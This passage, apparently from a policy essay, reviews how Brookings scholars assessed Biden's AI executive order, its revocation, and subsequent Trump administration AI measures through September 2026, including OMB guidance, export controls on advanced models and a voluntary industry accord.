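MacCarthy did not object to the reporting requirement, and he noted an administration official's warning that the government was prepared to enforce it in court. Outside national security, though, he found "pretty slim pickings". He wrote that Biden had told agency after agency to write voluntary standards and best practices "as if these optional measures are all that is needed". The Commerce Department's watermarking standards, for example, would apply only to government agencies.

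He wanted Congress to give existing agencies new powers and criticised Biden for not saying which powers they lacked. The only exception he saw was Biden's support for a privacy law to protect children. He suggested starting with a proposal by Alex Engler, a former Brookings scholar who had moved to the White House science office.

Chilson's testimony contains a partial answer, although he meant it as a warning to industry. He noted that the order did tell some agencies to propose legislation. He also argued that voluntary guidance often hardens into obligation:

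- If a company claims to follow a standard and does not, the Federal Trade Commission can accuse it of deception.
- After a data breach, the commission often looks at established best practices to decide whether the company acted unfairly.
- Courts could use NIST's testing standards to decide whether a developer had been negligent.

Voluntary standards may therefore have more force than MacCarthy allowed. But they usually gain that force only after something has gone wrong and a regulator or a victim has brought a case. They would not make a company watermark its output if the company had never promised to. MacCarthy was right that most of the order's protections depended on companies' goodwill.

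His complaint is compatible with Villasenor's, because someone could believe both that Biden used the wrong statute to compel AI developers and that agencies needed better statutes. Turner Lee came close to holding both views at the hearing when she said the dispute over the Defense Production Act would not arise if Congress set some parameters.

### One AI regulator or many

MacCarthy praised Biden for not setting up an agency to regulate AI. He argued that the benefits and risks of advanced AI appear only in particular applications, so the agencies that know each field should handle them. The Department of Health and Human Services, for instance, was to develop a system for assessing AI health technology before and after it reached the market. Biden deserves only limited credit for this, since he could not have given a new agency powers that Congress had withheld.

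Wheeler called for a new specialised agency in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, published in April 2023. Two months later, he described in Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* how it might work. He thought existing regulators could deal with old abuses that AI makes easier, such as fraud and discrimination, but that their statutes, which Congress had written for a slower industrial economy, were too rigid for newer problems.

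Under Wheeler's plan, the agency would identify a problem, set a deadline and publish a report with possible remedies. Experts from industry, civil society and government would then draft a code of conduct. The agency could edit the code line by line before approving and enforcing it. An advisory group would monitor the results and flag new problems. Wheeler pointed to similar arrangements in finance and electricity, where industry bodies write rules under a federal regulator's supervision.

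Wheeler was wary of licensing, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed to the Senate in May 2023. A licence raises costs for new competitors, and Wheeler compared it to a moat around the castles of dominant companies. He saw a possible role for some licensing but did not want to rely on it.

Wheeler and MacCarthy both wanted enforceable rules that varied with the way people used AI, but they disagreed about who should write them. MacCarthy's approach uses expertise that agencies already have, but hospitals, banks and schools may all use the same general model, and no single agency would be responsible for a flaw that affected all three. A new agency could deal with such a flaw, but Congress would have to create it, and the major questions doctrine would leave its broader decisions open to challenge.

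Wheeler's comment in the 2023 collection does not mention a new agency, but he had not given up on the idea. In May 2024 he argued that existing agencies lacked the necessary culture, structure and staff, according to the summary of the podcast *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2024). Thierer, like MacCarthy, preferred existing agencies, but he wanted to see what they could do with the powers they had before Congress added any more.

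### Other gaps

Other contributors to the 2023 collection wanted the order to cover more. Joseph Keller asked the United States to lead in requiring technology companies to report their environmental impact. The order made owners of large clusters report their computing power but not their use of electricity or water. Chinasa Okolo thought the government had not explained how it would involve the general public, especially the people most at risk of harm. She also warned that privacy technology offers limited help to people who do not know how to restrict the use of their data. Korinek, though relieved about frontier risks, wanted more preparation for the possibility that AI would soon be able to do almost all white-collar work.

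## What the scholars said after one year and after the revocation

Most of the six contributors to Brookings' anniversary collection (2024) approved of the agencies' work in the order's first year. West and Wheeler did not contribute. The collection came out around the presidential election, and Turner Lee noted in it that Trump already planned to revoke the order.

### Judgments after a year

Courtney Radsch reported that agencies had completed all 150 of their tasks. The figure came from the Biden administration's own report card and presumably covered only the tasks due by then, because the order's last deadline was more than five months away.

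Aaron Klein had faulted the order in 2023 for neglecting financial regulators. A year later he called the Treasury Department's response the "gold standard". Biden had asked Treasury only for a report on AI and cybersecurity risks, but the department also brought the financial regulators together for a two-day symposium, where Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen announced a public request for information on AI in finance. Klein had ties to this work, since Brookings co-hosted the symposium and he had written about the subject with a Treasury official. He was praising Treasury's effort, and he conceded that nobody yet knew what the regulators would do. The order itself still left out the independent regulators.

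Radsch called the order a "detailed roadmap" for responsible AI but thought it did little about the power of a few large technology companies. She worried that the government would add to that power by coming to depend on them as suppliers. She wanted officials to buy only from companies that met labour and environmental standards and respected copyright and privacy. She also wanted lawmakers to treat cloud providers as public utilities, a much larger change than anything in Order 14110.

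MacCarthy and Kerry both discussed the National Security Memorandum of 24 October 2024, which followed from the order. MacCarthy called it a "missed opportunity" because it avoided the question of lethal autonomous weapons, referring to them only through a declaration that almost 60 countries had signed. That declaration commits governments to follow international law and to "appropriately oversee" AI weapons, but it does not define appropriate oversight. The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by 2026, and MacCarthy wanted the United States to help shape it.

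Kerry viewed the memorandum more favorably. An accompanying framework barred security agencies from certain uses of AI, such as tracking people because they had exercised protected rights, and generally kept human judgment in intelligence work. He thought it resembled the European Union's AI Act. The two men were applying different standards, and a framework can restrict domestic surveillance while placing almost no limits on weapons.

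Turner Lee again asked for legislation. Without it, she wrote, the order's protections might cover only the government's own use and purchase of AI. She also thought the order left open how officials would identify and correct civil rights violations in opaque systems.

### How the OMB guidance worked

Kerry called the OMB guidance "perhaps the most consequential product" of the order, and Sorelle Friedler's whole comment was about it. The guidance consisted of two memoranda, one from March 2024 on how agencies use AI and one from October 2024 on how they buy it.

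The guidance defined rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI by its effects on people, and listed uses that agencies had to presume fell into one category or the other. Uses presumed to be rights-impacting included monitoring tenants in public housing, identifying criminal suspects and screening job applicants. The list matters because officials who want to avoid extra work can dispute a general definition more easily than a named use.

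Take the last of these. An agency that wanted to buy a system for ranking applicants would have to go through roughly these steps:

1. Treat the system as rights-impacting, because pre-employment screening is on the list.
2. Test it in the conditions in which the agency will use it. A supplier's results from a different employer would not be enough.
3. Check whether it treats demographic groups differently, for instance by ranking equally qualified women lower than men, and reduce any disparity.
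4. Report the use, and publish a plan for complying with the guidance as a whole.

For systems already in use, agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply, unless they obtained a waiver or an extension.

Kerry expected the effects to spread beyond government because suppliers seeking federal contracts would have to meet these conditions. That is plausible for a company that sells one product to everybody, but a company could also keep a separate version for the government, and Kerry offered no evidence of which would happen.

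Friedler was more cautious, because agencies could interpret the categories narrowly and had a poor record of reporting. An order from Trump's first term already required them to list their uses of AI, but the Justice Department listed only four in 2023. None was facial recognition, although congressional auditors had found that the department used it extensively.

*One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of federal grantmaking, identified another gap. It found that OMB had only suggested that grantmakers adopt the risk practices, and that there was little evidence they did. Under the guidance, a state agency that built an AI system for screening applicants with federal grant money therefore did not have to test it, though a federal agency using a similar system did.

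### What outlived the revocation

The introduction to the anniversary collection said that the order's tenets "may outlive any possible repeal" because federal agencies were doing so much of the work. Eleven weeks later, Trump revoked Order 14110 through section 2(ggg) of Order 14148, one entry in a long list, according to the legal notes reprinted by CustomsMobile. Three days after that, he signed Order 14179, which required officials to review "all policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions taken" under Biden's order, as Fortune (2025) reported. Order 14179 did not name the policies Trump objected to.

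At the time, the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* described three things the administration might do. It could keep Biden's policies but strip out the parts it considered burdensome, repeal them and write new ones, or repeal them and leave each agency to itself. For the work that Brookings scholars had praised most, the outcome was closest to the first:

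| Work | What remained | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| OMB guidance | Chief AI officers, lists of AI uses, and minimum practices for risky systems | New memoranda in April 2025 merged the two categories into "high-impact AI" and dropped the separate duty to assess and reduce demographic disparities |
| AI Safety Institute, the NIST body that tested advanced models | Testing of models by agreement with developers | The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
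| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | The voluntary framework itself | In July 2025 Trump's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change |

The reporting requirement for AI developers did not survive at all.

Goodwin's *Trump Administration Sets New Direction for AI Policy* (2025) listed the two OMB memoranda among the main developments of the administration's first months. In the job-screening example, an agency would still have to test the system and assess its risks, but step 3, which Friedler had singled out as one of the guidance's important protections, would no longer be a separate requirement.

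The guidance lasted partly because of agency work, but also because the law required it. The AI in Government Act of 2020 had told OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and a later statute required the lists of uses. Trump could rewrite the contents but could not simply abolish these requirements. This supports Turner Lee's and Wheeler's case for legislation better than it supports the introduction's prediction.

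The future of the AI Safety Institute was "uncertain at first", according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation that also covers the United States. It cites Kara Frederick, who became an assistant to Trump, as saying that the term "AI safety" had been poisoned. Dropping "safety" from the institute's name may have helped save its work.

The NIST framework is weak evidence for the prediction. The anniversary collection's introduction listed it among the achievements of the order's first year, but NIST had published it in January 2023, nine months before Biden signed the order. (This may be a confusion with a companion document on generative AI, which NIST published under the order in July 2024.) *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (September 2026) points out that the revocation could not end the framework, since it never depended on Order 14110, and still describes version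 1.0 as in effect. Turner Lee's July 2025 statement that NIST's efforts to reduce bias "will be eliminated" was too strong, at least for the framework.

So the introduction was about half right. Much of the administrative structure survived the order's revocation, but the concern with equity found throughout Biden's order mostly disappeared.

### A forecast from November 2024

Nine days after the election, Brookings' *AI policy directions in the new Trump administration* (2024) said Trump was likely to repeal Biden's order, which it called "regulation-heavy," and to rescind or modify the OMB guidance. Both happened, though the repeal was easy to predict because Trump had promised it.

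The article was less accurate about export controls, the rules that limit which technology American companies may supply abroad. It predicted that Trump would probably strengthen the restrictions on advanced AI chips, which were mainly meant to keep the chips from China. He lifted controls on chips instead, according to a commentary in The Verge summarised in The Week's *AI: The White House's policy pivot*. The article did not mention that his officials might apply export controls to AI models, as they did in June 2026.

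It correctly anticipated an attempt to override state AI laws, but not the means. It suggested that the administration could introduce federal legislation to override the state rules most damaging to American companies. Some Republicans tried and failed to attach a moratorium on state AI laws to bills that Congress had to pass. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025) explains that the order directed several agencies to act against those laws. Though Trump opposed Biden's approach to AI, he faced the same problem. Congress would not pass the law he wanted, so he had to work through agencies and the powers they already held.

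### The scholars on Trump's AI Action Plan

Trump published his AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, and West and Wheeler commented on it in Brookings' collection the following week. Neither mentioned the revocation in his comment. Both supported the plan's goal of leading the world in AI but doubted that it would succeed, West because of Trump's other policies and Wheeler because of a gap in the plan.

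West, concerned about research, called the plan's objectives "noble" but pointed out that universities were losing federal grants and foreign students faced new obstacles. He asked the administration to "reconcile what its right and left hands are doing". Raj Korpan noted that the plan gave the National Science Foundation a long list of new jobs after the administration had cancelled more than 1,600 of its grants. These changes reversed one of the less disputed parts of Order 14110. Even Villasenor, who objected to the reporting requirement, had liked Biden's research institutes and easier visas.

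Wheeler thought the plan's "fundamental flaw" was its lack of a competition policy. Without one, he argued, the dominant companies would discourage challengers and slow the development of new applications. He rejected "crushing regulation" but wrote that companies should not "write their own rulebook". His 2023 comment on Order 14110 had focused on the president's lack of authority. By 2025 he was more worried about the companies' power, a concern much closer to Radsch's.

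Klein's optimism about financial oversight had also faded. He and Jude Poirier wrote that the administration had dismantled the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervised the main credit-scoring company. But they praised the federal housing finance regulator for moving away from using only that company's scores.

Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*, published the same day, compares the two presidents. Biden's order warned that irresponsible AI had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities" and told agencies to guard against unlawful discrimination. Trump's order on "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" treated concern with equity as the danger and required companies selling AI to the government to keep it free of "ideological dogmas". The article argues that this is not deregulation, because developers have to guess what counts as ideological, and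 a wrong guess would hurt a small company more than it would hurt Google.

Friedler made a similar objection. She agreed that companies' content filters can be badly flawed, and her research had found that OpenAI's was likely to reject even superhero violence suitable for children. But she thought such decisions were "not for the government to make".

Trump acted through government purchasing, which Wheeler and his co-author had recommended in September 2023 because it is hard to block in court. It is just as hard to block when a president uses it for purposes they would oppose. The *politicize AI* article calls Trump's conditions a violation of the First Amendment. That argument would be strongest if officials punished a company for what its public chatbot said, and it is weaker where the government only specifies the product it wants for its own staff.

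Wheeler continued to warn about concentration in AI. At a Brookings panel in December 2025, he said three companies controlled two-thirds of AI computing power, as Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reported. In March 2026 the White House published a national policy framework made up largely of recommendations to Congress. Wheeler had wanted Congress to make the decisions, but in Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), he and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, dismissed the recommendations as "bromides" because they did not address who controls AI. They asked for enforceable duties, fair access to models and computing power, and an expert federal agency like the one Wheeler had proposed before Biden signed his order.

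### Voluntary review and a forced withdrawal

In June 2026 Trump moved towards oversight of advanced models by signing an order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It set up a voluntary framework for companies to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. In CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews praised the order for rejecting formal licensing but saw hints of a growing government role. According to The Week's *Where does the Trump administration really stand on AI?*, The Atlantic called the order "relatively toothless" because most big developers already had agreements that let the government test their models.

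On 12 June the Commerce Department used a stronger tool, export controls, to order Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to deny foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both from all users, presumably because a company that serves the public can't easily tell which of its users are foreign. The models returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of its next model.

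Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Lawfare publishes in cooperation with Brookings, but its authors are not necessarily Brookings scholars. The description is fair if companies now believe they need the government's consent before a release. The licence is unusual, though, because a company cannot look up the conditions for getting one. Nolan (2026) reported in August that Washington was keeping its rules for evaluating models private, and that this annoyed smaller developers. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work, where people could see and question it.

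These events count against part of what Wheeler said in 2023 about the limits of presidential power. The reporting requirement only produced information, but an export directive took two finished products off the market without a new statute. The threat of another directive also gives companies a reason to cooperate with a review that is officially voluntary.

But export law reaches a model through the foreigners who might use it, so it offers little help with a system that only Americans use. It also would not obviously let a president make a company test for discrimination or accept an independent audit. The voluntary review fits Wheeler's account too. The administration first proposed 90 days and negotiated down to 30, which it would hardly have needed to do if it could have ordered the companies to take part. Wheeler was right about how narrow the president's power was, though he underestimated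 how forcefully a president could use it.

Kerry (2026) criticised the directive for another reason, arguing in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* that it undermined Trump's own plan to sell American AI abroad. He had been acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance drove foreign customers to look for other suppliers, and he expected the directive to have the same effect. By his count, 46 countries were already paying for AI projects meant to make them less dependent on others.

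Kerry said the administration had lurched within weeks from opposing all regulation, to voluntary review, to "effectively shutting down the most advanced models". He asked Congress to pass legislation that would create a regular process for reviewing such models and add duties of reasonable care, privacy protection and transparency. Less than two years earlier, in the anniversary collection, he had endorsed the legal scholar Anu Bradford's description of Biden's order as "the mother of all AI legislation".

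### The "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump announced another voluntary measure, a one-page agreement with the heads of large AI companies. He called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026). Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). They promised "robust internal controls" against hacking and partnerships with outside auditors, but the agreement stated no consequences for breaking these promises.

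Wheeler had argued for public rules that month in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026). In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objected that the accord let the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could then make an audit nearly useless by limiting what the auditor may examine.

MacCarthy had made much the same complaint about Biden's voluntary standards, but it applies more strongly to the accord, because Order 14110 at least had one duty backed by a statute. The accord may still have some legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken promise as deception, as Chilson had warned about voluntary standards. The commission would first have to decide what "robust" means and be willing to bring the case.
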